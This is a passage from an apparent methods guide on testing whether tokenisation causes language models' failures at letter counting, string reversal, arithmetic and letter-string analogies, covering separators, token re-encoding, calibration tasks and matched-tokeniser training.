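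The location of the errors also supports the token explanation. Singh and Strouse gave GPT-3.5 another 1,300 problems, 100 for each possible combination of input and answer lengths. With plain digits, it solved 94% of the problems whose answer was as long as one of the inputs, but 8.25% of those whose answer was longer than both. In the second group, it got the first three digits right and nearly always got the fourth wrong. The first three digits are the first token of the answer, and the fourth begins the second token. With commas inserted from the right, it solved 98% of all 1,300 problems. The number of carries made no clear difference, so harder arithmetic is unlikely to be the cause.

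An experimenter who can send token IDs directly to a model can group the digits into tokens from the right without changing the text, as the next section describes.

### Strings written as lists

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar comparison on letters, asking GPT-4o mini to count the a's in random strings of a's and b's, with 1,000 strings for each range of lengths. They wrote the strings in four formats: plain, with spaces, with commas and spaces, and with extra delimiters that gave each letter its own token. In one condition the model gave only the answer, and in another they prompted it to write down a running count as it went through the string.

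| Format | 10–20 letters, answer only | 10–20 letters, running count | 30–40 letters, answer only | 30–40 letters, running count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain string | 30.1% | 45.7% | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| Spaces | 46.2% | 58.4% | 7.5% | 10.9% |
| Commas and spaces | 56.0% | 55.4% | 10.2% | 28.1% |
| One token per letter | 50.7% | 96.8% | 7.9% | 56.1% |

On the longer strings, separators helped a great deal when the model wrote out a running count, but changed accuracy by at most four points when it gave only the answer. The answer-only condition had a floor effect, so a researcher who tested only that condition might have wrongly concluded that tokens do not matter. Without separators, writing a running count lowered accuracy from 6.4% to 2.0%.

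The best format varied by model. With 30 to 40 letters and a running count, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 50.6% on plain strings, 87.3% with one token per letter and 91.4% with commas and spaces. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the format with the most delimiters led Claude to write longer steps with irrelevant details, such as each letter's position.

They compared plain strings with lists for reversing and sorting, again with GPT-4o mini. With 10 to 15 random letters and ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the model correctly reversed 8.6% of the plain strings and 38.1% of the lists. It correctly sorted 3.3% of the plain strings and 8.7% of the lists, so most of the difficulty of sorting letters remained with separators. Accuracy on sorting digits improved much more, from 7.9% to 33.0%.

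Zhang and colleagues attribute these gaps to tokenisation, but they did not include a control of equal length. A list has more tokens than a plain string, and the extra marks may prompt the model to work through the letters more carefully. Accuracy also varied in their experiments when every letter had its own token. In strings of 80 to 100 letters drawn from z, b, r and e, GPT-4o mini counted the z's correctly 61.6% of the time and the e's 51.9% of the time. Token boundaries cannot explain that difference, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that rare letters are easier to track.

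### What else a separator changes

Uzan and Pinter, who built *CharBench* (2025), a benchmark of questions about the number and position of letters in words, object that separators add noise. Like the longer input and unfamiliar text mentioned earlier, this noise can lower accuracy, so a separator may improve the token boundaries and still leave the score unchanged.

Other work suggests that the choice of symbol can matter by itself. *Grounding Long-Context Reasoning with Contextual Normalization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports a test in which Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, looked up a value in a list of 40 labelled entries. Accuracy tended to be lower with symbols that produced more tokens (a correlation of −0.82), although this did not hold everywhere. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) varies the character between the solved examples in a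 prompt, and the character it recommends depends on the model and the subject. A result from a single separator may therefore apply only to that separator.

Three additions to the experiment answer most of the objection.

If spaces, hyphens and line breaks all raise accuracy, the token boundaries they share are a better explanation than the appearance of any one separator. The experimenter needs to confirm that the tokeniser splits the text in the same places with each of them.

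Adding hyphens only where the tokeniser already cuts a word helps distinguish the effect of the hyphens from the effect of the cuts. If a tokeniser cuts "strawberry" into [str, aw, berry], then "str-aw-berry" adds hyphens but keeps the letters grouped as before, while "s-t-r-a-w-b-e-r-r-y" separates them all. The difference in accuracy between the plain word and "str-aw-berry" estimates the effect of the hyphens, and the difference between the two hyphenated versions estimates the effect of the cuts. Suppose a model scores 60% on plain words, 50% on words with hyphens at the old cuts and 70% on fully separated words. Full separation gains only 10 points over plain words because the new cuts raise accuracy by 20 points and the hyphens lower it by 10.

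"Str-aw-berry" has two hyphens and the fully separated word has nine, so the two versions also differ in length. To make the lengths equal, the experimenter can add filler to the shorter one, such as a fixed series of symbols after the word. The experimenter also needs to check the token counts, because a tokeniser may merge a run of hyphens into one token.

Singh and Strouse's addition experiment has all three, which is why its conclusion is stronger than that of the experiment with lists.

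### Testing the basic operation alone

Separators cannot show whether a model could handle the original strings all along and failed at something else. For that, the experimenter asks for the basic operation by itself, on the same strings and in the same format:

| Full task | Basic operation to test alone |
|---|---|
| Count the r's in a word | Spell the word |
| Reverse a string | Copy the string |
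| Follow a chain of pointers | Find the one word that begins with "ap" |
| Add two long numbers | Name the digit in the hundreds place |

Accuracy on single matches predicts accuracy on the full task, by the same calculation as for the pointer-following chains. With ten matches, 99% accuracy on each predicts about 90% for the chain, and 95% predicts about 60%. If the model scores far below the prediction, it probably has trouble combining the steps. If it gets only 30% of single matches right, that is enough to explain its failure on the chain, and the experimenter should look at the tokens next.

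Thomm and colleagues' pointer-following experiment did not include this test. Asking GPT-4 for single matches in the same lists would have helped show whether it could not compare the letter pairs or only lost its place.

Guessing can make a basic test misleading. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that several open models, including versions of Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, counted letters with close to the 33% accuracy expected from random answers. The Gemma and Qwen models gave the same count almost every time, usually 1, while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly over the possible counts. A model that always answers 1 would do well on a test in which most words contain the letter once, so each possible count needs to be the correct answer equally often.

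The test must also use the operation the task requires. Hiraoka and Inui argue that a model's success at spelling words does not extend to spelling them backwards or inserting letters. A perfect spelling score is therefore weak evidence that a model can reverse a string.

### The letter-string analogy debate

A dispute about analogies shows how much the design of such a test matters. In a letter-string analogy, the solver sees one string change and applies the same change to another. For example, if "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", then "i j k l" should become "i j k m". Webb, Holyoak and Lu found in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) that GPT-3 outperformed 57 university students on a set of these problems. They took this as evidence of a general ability to reason by analogy.

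In *Response*, Hodel and West (2024) suspected that GPT-3's training data contained similar problems. They scrambled the alphabet, so that it began "x y l k w b", printed the new order in the prompt, and made each change move two places along the alphabet instead of one. GPT-3's accuracy fell below 10% on four of the six types of problem, while 121 students continued to do well. GPT-3 still did well on the other two types, removing a repeated letter and sorting. In these, every letter of the answer is already in the string, so the model does not need to find a new one in the alphabet.

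Hodel and West included a comprehension check, a simpler test of whether the model could work with the changed rules at all. They gave GPT-3 the same kinds of analogy with one change at a time, and counted it as able to process a change if it kept at least 30% of its original accuracy. GPT-3 passed on everything except problems that replace the first letter with the one before it in the scrambled alphabet. The check was weak because a model could lose up to 70% of its accuracy and still pass. It also used whole analogies, so it could not separate handling letters from reasoning about them.

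In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that GPT-3 had failed because the problems require counting, which language models are known to do badly. A solver has to convert each letter into its position in the scrambled alphabet, they argued. They gave the problems to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code, which it used to look up the positions. It solved 40 of 60 problems with steps of one place and 30 of 60 with steps of two, about as well as people did. GPT-4 without code did significantly worse.

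This comparison changed two things at once. The prompt for GPT-4 without code asked for only the answer, while the version with code could reason at length before answering. The improvement could come from the code, the written reasoning or both. A third condition, with reasoning but no code, would have separated them. On ten problems that extended a sequence by a step of two places, GPT-4 failed the nine where it did not use code to measure the step and solved the one where it did. This favours the code, but ten problems are too few to settle the matter.

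Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, rejected the claim that the task needs counting. A solver who knows which letter comes next does not need to know that "b" is the sixth letter. Their comprehension check tested this step by printing a scrambled alphabet and asking for the letter after or before a given one. The table shows the results for letters that the scrambling affected, next to accuracy on the simplest analogies across all their alphabets.

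| Solver | Letter after | Letter before | Simplest analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 82% | Not tested | 48.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 95% | 75% | 35.0% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 97% | 45.2% |
| People | Not tested | Not tested | 75.4% |

GPT-4 almost never failed to find a neighbouring letter. An analogy that changes the last letter takes about two such steps, one to recognise the change and one to apply it, so an error rate of 3% per step would give an accuracy of about 94%. GPT-4's actual accuracy was less than half that, so single look-ups in the alphabet were not the obstacle. The check does not cover steps of two places, for which the counting argument is strongest. It also tests one look-up at a time, whereas the analogies required several before the model wrote anything. The evidence fits a model that can do each step but cannot combine them without writing.

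All these studies put spaces between the letters, as in "[x y l k]", so split or merged letters cannot explain the drop in accuracy. A smaller problem is that the first letter of each string follows a bracket while the others follow a space, so it usually has a different token from the same letter in the printed alphabet. This affects the problems that replace the first letter, the only type on which GPT-3 failed Hodel and West's check. But GPT-3.5 was also worse at naming the letter before a given letter than the letter after it in Lewis and Mitchell's check, where the answers had no brackets. Looking backwards is probably harder in itself, since an induction head finds what came after an earlier token. Printing each letter on its own line would remove the difference in tokens.

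### When the model can write the letters out itself

A model that is allowed to reason before it answers can add separators itself. In 2024, Singh and Strouse gave GPT-3.5 addition problems in plain digits, with examples that repeated each problem with commas before solving it. The model did nearly as well as when the question already contained commas. It improved much less when the examples put commas only in the answer, so most of the gain came from rewriting the problem with commas before solving it.

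In 2025, Zhang and colleagues asked o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model, to count letters in plain strings of 30 to 40 letters without using tools. It was right half the time. In one printed failure, it listed the letters one by one, numbered each "a", and arrived at 27 when there were 26. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning cannot compensate for a defective tokeniser, but they did not test o1 on separated strings, so its errors could have come from the tokens or from losing track of a long list.

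Newer models do far better on the scrambled alphabet. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave Webb and colleagues' problems to five models, with 600 problems for each step size.

| Model | Steps of one place | Steps of two places |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
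| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

People had scored 51.5% with steps of two places in the earlier study. With low reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 solved 89.3% of the problems with steps of one place, ten points below its score with high effort. Long and colleagues did not test the models without reasoning and do not state whether the models could run code. They also used only one scrambled alphabet, and Webb and colleagues had already published their problems online, so newer models may have seen them in training. When Webb and colleagues tried a second alphabet with GPT-4, its accuracy was almost the same, so memorisation is a less likely explanation for that model's results.

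If separators make no difference for a model that reasons before answering, the model may have spelled the string out in its reasoning, and the same tokens could still cause failures when it has to answer immediately. It is therefore worth running the plain and separated versions both with reasoning and without it, or with reasoning at its lowest setting if it cannot be turned off.

The model's written reasoning can also show whether it performed the basic operation correctly on each item. If the model lists the letters before counting them, a program can compare the list with the original string. A wrong list suggests a problem with reading or copying the string, while a correct list with a wrong total suggests a problem with counting. If a hosted model hides its reasoning, the prompt can ask for the spelled-out string in the answer. That request may itself improve accuracy, so it should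 be a separate condition.

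## Feeding the same text to the model as different tokens

Inserting separators moves token boundaries but also changes the text. A researcher who can send token IDs directly to the model can move the boundaries without changing any characters. This control, called re-encoding, replaces a prompt's canonical tokenisation with a non-canonical one. For example, if a tokeniser splits "strawberry" into [str, aw, berry], the researcher can instead send ten single-letter tokens that still spell "strawberry".

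Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, explain why re-encoding the same text isolates tokenisation better than editing the prompt. A typo can move token boundaries, make a word harder to recognise or change the meaning, so a change in score could come from any of these. Re-encoding changes only the token boundaries, but the new sequence is usually longer and was rare or absent in the model's training data.

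### Supplying the token numbers

The control needs a model that accepts token numbers as input, which in practice means one with open weights.

1. Encode the whole prompt, including the chat template, with the model's own tokeniser and save the result.
2. Choose which tokens to replace, and leave the special tokens and the template alone.
3. Replace each chosen token with shorter vocabulary entries that spell the same bytes.
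4. Decode the new sequence and compare it with the original text byte by byte. Reject any sequence that differs.
5. Send the numbers directly to the model, and log the numbers that it receives in case the software adds a token at the start.
6. Run both versions on the same items with the same settings.

Studies differ in which parts of the prompt they re-encode. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) re-encoded the instruction, the question and the answer options but not the system prompt. An experimenter who suspects that the tokenisation of particular strings affects the result can re-encode only those strings, so the instructions keep their usual tokens.

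If the method is random, each item needs several draws, and its score should be their average. Jain and colleagues drew 256 re-encodings for each of five programming problems, and 20 of the 1,280 led to a correct program. Each problem had at least one success, so a researcher who kept only the best draw would have counted all five as solved.

### Three ways to re-encode a string

*StochasTok* (Sims, Foster and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy vocabulary that is convenient for working through the methods. The letters e, x, a, m, p and l are numbered 0 to 5, "exam" is 6, "ple" is 7 and "example" is 8. The canonical tokenisation of "example" is [8].

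**One token per character.** The program looks up each letter and gets [0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 0]. This works directly for English. A character that takes several bytes may have no token of its own, and then the program has to use one token per byte.

**Random splitting.** The program starts from the canonical tokens and breaks them into smaller ones. The toy vocabulary can spell "example" in five ways:

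- [8]
- [6, 7]
- [6, 4, 5, 0]
- [0, 1, 2, 3, 7]
- [0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 0]

Zheng and colleagues use an algorithm that makes all five spellings equally likely. It counts how many spellings begin with each possible first piece, which here is two for "e", two for "exam" and one for "example". It picks the first piece with probabilities 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5, then repeats the process on the rest of the string. On average, one draw in five leaves the token whole, so an experimenter who wants every token split has to draw again in those cases.

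Sims and colleagues use a simpler procedure that repeatedly picks a token and splits it into two. It turns [8] into [6, 7] and then stops before reaching single letters, because neither "exam" nor "ple" can be made from exactly two entries. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that this procedure misses some tokenisations and favours others, and propose uniform alternatives.

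**BPE-dropout.** *BPE-Dropout* (Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita, 2019) introduced this method for training translation systems. The method runs ordinary BPE, except that at each step it drops each possible merge with probability p and applies the highest-ranked merge left. It makes a new random draw at every step and stops when no merges are left. Setting p = 0 gives ordinary BPE, and p = 1 gives single characters.

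Suppose the merge rules for "example" are, in order, e+x, a+m, p+l, pl+e, ex+am and exam+ple. One run could go like this:

| Tokens so far | Possible merges | Dropped | Applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| e, x, a, m, p, l, e | e+x, a+m, p+l | a+m | e+x |
| ex, a, m, p, l, e | a+m, p+l | None | a+m |
| ex, am, p, l, e | p+l, ex+am | p+l | ex+am |
| exam, p, l, e | p+l | None | p+l |
| exam, pl, e | pl+e | pl+e | None, so stop |

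The result is [exam, pl, e], but the toy vocabulary has no number for "pl". Sims and colleagues warn that this can happen with real tokenisers, because some remove intermediate pieces from the finished vocabulary. Others keep every piece. If the program substitutes an "unknown" symbol, the text changes and the check in step 4 fails. The program can instead draw again or split the missing piece into single letters.

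The value of p controls how finely BPE-dropout splits the text. Provilkov and colleagues found that p = 0.1 made sentences about 1.25 times as long in tokens. Random splitting can be controlled in a similar way, as when Jain and colleagues reconsider each canonical token with a probability that they vary from 0 to 1.

### Cuts that suit the task

Random cuts can break a task unit as easily as isolate it, so choosing the new tokens by hand is better when the experimenter already suspects a particular boundary.

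Arithmetic provides the clearest example. Llama 3.1's tokeniser splits 8492079913 into [849, 207, 991, 3], but Zheng and colleagues supplied [8, 492, 079, 913] so that the digit groups of two ten-digit numbers lined up by place value. Both versions have the same ten characters and four tokens, so this experiment does not need the extra conditions that the comma experiments described earlier used to rule out the added symbol and the longer prompt as explanations.

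Re-encoding could also settle the question about spaces that the pointer-following experiment left open. On an open model with all the necessary pieces in its vocabulary, the experimenter can compare three encodings of a word such as "gn4ap", where an underscore stands for a space:

| Encoding | Tokens for " gn4ap" | Same token for a pair at the start and end of a word? |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | [_gn, 4, ap] | No |
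| Space separated | [_, gn, 4, ap] | Yes |
| Single characters | [_, g, n, 4, a, p] | Yes, but two tokens per pair |

The second row does the same job as the extra digit in "0gn4ap" without changing the list.

Zheng and colleagues observe that models generally reply in canonical tokens, whatever tokens the prompt uses, so changing the prompt's tokens does not remove errors that come from the answer's tokens. For example, in the sum 8492079913 + 4877278482 = 13369358395, a canonical answer is [133, 693, 583, 95], which does not line up with the regrouped inputs.

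### What unfamiliar tokens cost

Zheng and colleagues measured how accurately models answer re-encoded prompts from 20 benchmarks, eleven of them multiple-choice and nine asking for short answers. They tested three instruction-tuned models with seven or eight billion parameters: Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The table shows how much of its original accuracy each model kept, on average.

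| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

These models had trained almost entirely on canonical tokens, so the figures for Qwen are surprisingly high. But the averages overstate how well the weaker models did, because random guessing gets some multiple-choice questions right. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions with four options, OLMo 2's accuracy fell from 85.4% to 36.4% when it read the text as single characters. It kept 43% of its original accuracy, but random guessing would have scored 25%, which is 29% of the original.

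The drop in accuracy depends heavily on the model. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* reports that, on the same questions, feeding the text as single characters lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 models by 24.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 6.7 at three billion and 2.3 at seven billion. Mistral 7B fell from 83.5% to 25.1%, about what guessing would give. A character task run on Mistral in this way would show nothing about the canonical tokens, because the model can barely process a prompt split into single characters.

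When Zheng and colleagues varied the dropout probability p in BPE-dropout from 0.1 to 0.9, accuracy generally fell as the prompts grew longer in tokens relative to their canonical tokenisation.

Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the experiment in 2026 with two newer models and 27 languages, on six benchmarks. Averaged over languages, the relative loss of accuracy was as follows:

| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
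|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Random splits reduced Llama's performance about twice as much as Zheng and colleagues had found, although the benchmarks also differed. Performance fell more in languages that the tokeniser cuts into more pieces per word, and somewhat less in larger models. On a multilingual set of mathematics problems, random splits reduced performance by 21.1% for Qwen3 4B and 16.2% for Qwen3 14B.

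Ghosh and Jyothi also tried re-encodings at most 5% longer than the canonical sequence, to see whether length explained the losses. In Hungarian, accuracy on science questions still fell from 78.9% to 71.1%, so length did not fully explain the loss there. In English, accuracy was 88.0% with canonical tokens and 87.9% with the re-encodings, so moving a few token boundaries in ordinary English hardly affects accuracy.

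These prompts all used real words, which early layers can rebuild from their letters. *Word Recovery* found that deleting the rebuilt words from the model's internal vectors lowered accuracy, so a model given single-character tokens may not work letter by letter. Re-encoding random strings such as "kqbc" could hurt performance more or less than re-encoding English does, and an experimenter has to measure the effect.

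### When re-encoding raises accuracy

Zheng and colleagues built four tasks for Llama 3.1 8B where they expected a different tokenisation to help. They split the text into single characters for the first three tasks and grouped digits from the right for the fourth, arithmetic.

| Task | Items | Canonical tokens | Re-encoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count a letter in a word | 1,001 | 66.5% | 73.5% |
| Write words whose initials spell an acronym | 3,594 | 49.7% | 57.4% |
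| Choose the right description of a piece of code | 4,800 | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| Add or subtract ten-digit numbers | 1,000 | 36.5% | 70.2% |

None of these gains is likely to be chance. The smallest, in letter counting, has a 95% interval of about 3 to 11 points.

The arithmetic result is the strongest evidence, because accuracy nearly doubled while the text and the number of tokens stayed the same. Llama could already do many of these sums, but the canonical grouping led it to get them wrong. The code result is harder to explain, because choosing a description does not obviously depend on letters, and single-character tokens lowered Llama's score on all eleven ordinary multiple-choice benchmarks. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the model benefits from more direct access to spelling, but they did not test this.

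The same single-character tokens lowered all three models' scores on CUTE, a benchmark that asks models to spell and to rearrange letters and words. Qwen fell from 70.0% to 61.2%, Llama from 68.0% to 52.7% and OLMo 2 from 55.3% to 49.6%. Llama had improved at counting letters with the same change of tokens.

The likely reason is that re-encoding has two opposite effects. It can expose the task's units, which helps, and it makes the prompt unfamiliar, which hurts. The score shows only the sum:

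change in accuracy = benefit of better units − cost of unfamiliar tokens

A fall in performance means that the alternative tokens did more harm than good. It does not rule out a problem with the canonical tokens, because the benefit of replacing them may still have been substantial. A rise is stronger evidence of such a problem, because it occurs only when the benefit exceeds the harm.

A rise in score can still mislead if the model was failing for another reason. Ghosh and Jyothi found that Qwen3 4B often ignored the instruction to answer with a single letter. It scored 25.9% on a set of four-option questions, which is about chance. With random splits, its score rose by more than a quarter in relative terms. They treat these results as arbitrary. Reading a sample of the model's answers would reveal such a problem.

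### A calibration task

To estimate how much unfamiliar tokens lower accuracy, the experimenter can run a calibration task that doesn't depend on characters but uses the same model, prompt format and kind of re-encoding. For letter counting, the experimenter can keep the same words and ask whether each one names something edible. For a list of random strings, the experimenter might ask which item comes third. With the canonical tokenisation, accuracy on the calibration task should be similar to accuracy on the main task, well above chance and well below 100%.

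If A is accuracy on the main task and B is accuracy on the calibration task, the estimated effect of the new boundaries is

(A re-encoded − A canonical) − (B re-encoded − B canonical)

Suppose splitting the text into single letters lowers the letter-counting score from 60% to 55% and the calibration-task score from 62% to 50%. The estimated effect of single letters on counting is −5 − (−12) = +7 points, so they helped even though the raw score fell. The calculation assumes that unfamiliar tokens lower both scores by the same number of points, so two or three calibration tasks are safer than one.

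Steger and colleagues' results allow this comparison with real data. They gave an eight-billion-parameter Llama model ten solved examples and then a question, which they re-encoded with about three random splits per canonical token. One task was a language game with questions such as which of four words has the most n's. The other six were ordinary multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Task | Canonical question | Re-encoded question | Change |
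|---|---|---|---|
| Language game | 83.8% | 72.3% | −11.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 78.2% | 73.8% | −4.4 |
| COPA | 92.0% | 88.2% | −3.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 68.4% | 65.2% | −3.2 |
| HellaSwag | 54.8% | 51.2% | −3.6 |
| PIQA | 81.4% | 80.2% | −1.2 |
| Social IQa | 52.4% | 47.2% | −5.2 |

The ordinary benchmarks fell by 3.6 points on average, so the language game lost about eight points more than the unfamiliar tokens would explain. Random pieces are therefore worse than canonical tokens for this game, perhaps because the model has learned how common tokens are spelled. Splitting the text into single letters might still work better than either.

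The tokenisation of the solved examples also affects accuracy. The losses in the table are for prompts with canonically tokenised examples and a re-encoded question. When Steger and colleagues split the examples as well, accuracy on the re-encoded language game rose from 72.3% to as much as 80.7%, recovering most of the loss. An experimenter should re-encode the examples the same way as the test item, or run both versions.

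The same reasoning applies to CUTE. With single characters, Qwen kept 87% of its CUTE score and Llama 78%, close to their averages of 91% and 79% over all the benchmarks, so their falls on CUTE are about what unfamiliar tokens cause in general. OLMo 2 kept 90% of its CUTE score against an average of 62%, which hints at a benefit from seeing single characters, hidden by the general fall in scores. But it also kept 90% on DROP, a reading test that does not ask about spelling, so this is weak evidence.

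### Why base models write misspelt text

Base models have been trained on ordinary text but have not had instruction tuning, the later training on pairs of instructions and responses. Zheng and colleagues found that base models given prompts split into single-character tokens write text full of errors such as "Yoou" and "haviin". At best, 32% of the words that the OLMo 2 and Llama base models wrote were on a list of 10,000 common English words. Instruction tuning improved the output, mostly in its first stage.

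Zheng and colleagues suggest that a prompt in unusual tokens looks misspelt to the model. A base model continues a text in the same style, so it produces more misspellings. An instruction-tuned model has learned to answer fluently however the instruction is written.

They tested this on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. When asked to repeat a re-encoded word and correct any typos, the base model was right 90.8% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 92.0%, so both recognised most of the words. The models then had to pick the misspelt word from a pair, such as "farmer" in single letters and "farme" in canonical tokens. The base model scored 48.2% and the instruction-tuned model 55.8%, where guessing gives 50%. This fits the explanation, but the models may simply be poor at spotting misspellings, and there was no baseline with both words in canonical tokens to rule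 that out.

A further experiment supports the idea that the key factor is the separation between instruction and response. Zheng and colleagues instruction-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model, and 79% of the words it then wrote were on the list. When they left out the template that separates the two turns, the figure was 7%. A plain template with the words "Question" and "Answer" worked about as well as the original.

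A base model's garbled reply is therefore poor evidence that it cannot do the task. The experimenter can instead use the instruction-tuned version or, as Steger and colleagues did, avoid free-text replies by comparing the probabilities the model gives to a fixed set of answers.

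## Training matched models that differ only in their tokeniser

Re-encoding gives a finished model tokens that were rare in its training, so the result always mixes the effect of the new boundaries with the effect of unfamiliar tokens. An experimenter can avoid the second effect by training several models from scratch, each with its own tokeniser. If the models share the same training text, architecture (the layout of the network) and optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the network's values), any difference between them must come from the tokeniser or from chance.

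Training, unlike prompting, also lets the experimenter use one kind of token in the question and another in the answer, and test the model at intervals during training to see when an ability appears. Thomm and colleagues' small models all read single characters, so the study had no subword model to compare them with.

The method suits tasks that a small model can learn from data the experimenter can generate or download. Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2025), in *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it*, trained each of their models in 20 minutes to 10 hours on an Apple M2 Pro, a personal-computer processor. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, trained 720 models, each in about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The computation needed rises quickly with model size. Gigant, Peng and Quesnelle (2026), in *Decoupling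 the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training*, used about 160 processor-hours for each model of 1.7 billion parameters (learned values).

Another option is to use the fourteen models released in *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025), which share the same architecture, data, training budget and initialisation but each use a different existing tokeniser.

### What to hold equal

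Two models with different vocabularies usually differ in size as well, because a model stores a vector for every vocabulary entry. Bunzeck and Zarrieß compared character models with 102 entries and BPE models with 8,002. Their smallest models use vectors of 128 numbers, with one set for reading tokens and another for writing them, so the BPE model has

(8,002 − 102) × 128 × 2 = 2,022,400

more parameters than the character model, 2,508,416 against 486,016. Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*, point out that vocabulary alone moves the TokSuite models from 1.3 to 2.3 billion parameters.

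Baeumel and colleagues kept the parameter counts equal by giving every model the same vocabulary of 1,003 entries and letting each tokenisation use only some of them. Where the vocabularies must differ, the experimenter can train two character models, one with the same layout as the subword model and a larger one with the same total number of parameters.

Text and training steps are also hard to match at the same time. In *MDL-Calibrated Significance-Gain Pair Encoding* (2026), three tokenisers with equal vocabulary sizes cut the same 500,000 characters into 179,765, 185,053 and 194,416 tokens. One pass through the text would have given the third model 8% more updates than the first. The study gave all three models the same number of updates, with 256 tokens in each training window, so the third was trained on about 7.5% less text than the first.

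The conflict is much larger for byte models. Gigant and colleagues counted 4.75 bytes per token in English text under Llama 3's tokeniser, so a byte model that takes the same number of steps reads less than a quarter of the text. If it reads the same text, it has to compute over more than four times as many tokens. Conclusions are safest when they hold under both rules.

Scores also vary by chance, because training starts from random values and uses the examples in a random order, both set by a number called the random seed. Meister retrained five tokeniser configurations three or four times each, changing only the seed, and scored the models in bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of unseen text. The standard deviation of the scores was 0.00109. Among the 23 best models in the main ranking, 19 of the 22 gaps between neighbours were smaller than this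 standard deviation.

Scores on a test of short programming problems had a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points across seeds. With ten seeds per tokeniser, the standard error of the difference between the two average scores would be 6.4 × √(2/10), or about 2.9 points, so a gap of five points could be due to chance.

The best learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model's weights, can differ between tokenisers, so tuning it for only one of them can put the others at a disadvantage.

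A character or byte model is a useful baseline because its token boundaries never depend on the surrounding letters. In English text, each letter is one token.

### Crossing the tokens of the question and the answer

Token boundaries affect a model both when it reads and when it writes. In training, the model predicts one token at a time, and the optimiser corrects each prediction. If 578 is one token, the model must work out all three digits before it writes anything, and it gets no credit for a partly correct answer. Splitting the number into 5, 7 and 8 gives it three easier predictions, with a correction for each.

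Baeumel and colleagues argue that tokenisation affects performance through this output side. To test the idea, they trained small models to add two numbers with a sum of at most 999. They varied whether each digit or each three-digit number was a token, separately for the question and the answer, which gave four conditions.

Each model had four layers, vectors of 256 numbers and about 3.4 million parameters, and trained for 200,000 steps in batches of 256 problems. Only the answer's tokens counted towards the loss. The team trained a model for every combination of the four conditions, three learning rates, six strengths of weight decay (a setting that pulls the model's weights towards zero) and ten seeds, for a total of 4 × 3 × 6 × 10 = 720 models.

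In the main experiment, they wrote every number backwards, so 578 became 875. Carries move from the units to the tens to the hundreds, so a model that writes the units first never needs a digit it has not yet reached. They repeated the experiment with numbers in the normal order. The table shows how many of 500 unseen problems the saved models solved, averaged over the five most accurate per condition for units first and the four most accurate for the normal order. The examples use the normal order.

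| Question | Answer | Tokens for 347 + 231 = 578 | Units first | Normal order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Digits | [3, 4, 7, +, 2, 3, 1, =, 5, 7, 8] | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Digits | Whole number | [3, 4, 7, +, 2, 3, 1, =, 578] | 98.9% | 95.7% |
| Whole numbers | Digits | [347, +, 231, =, 5, 7, 8] | 98.6% | 100.0% |
| Whole numbers | Whole number | [347, +, 231, =, 578] | 85.3% | 89.9% |

In the units-first accuracies, the input and output sides matter about equally, contrary to Baeumel and colleagues' conclusion that the output side drives the differences and the input side hardly matters. Switching the answer from digits to whole numbers lowers accuracy by 1.1 points if the question is in digits and 13.3 if it is in whole numbers, an average of 7.2. Switching the question lowers it by 1.4 points if the answer is in digits and 13.6 if it is in whole numbers, an average of 7.5. Only the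 model with whole numbers on both sides falls well behind.

The case for the output side rests more on the training curves than on the table. The table includes only the best saved models from 180 training runs per condition, so it shows what each condition can achieve. The curves show how reliably the models learn, covering all ten seeds at a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay of 0.01. At that setting, models learned quickly and reliably in both conditions with digit answers, but not in either condition with whole-number answers.

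However, that setting did not suit the two mixed conditions. All ten of their best saved models used a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of at least 0.1. The curves are therefore good evidence that the answer's tokens affect how easily a model learns at one setting, but weak evidence that the question's tokens do not matter. A fairer comparison would use the best setting for each condition and report how many of the ten seeds reached, say, 95%.

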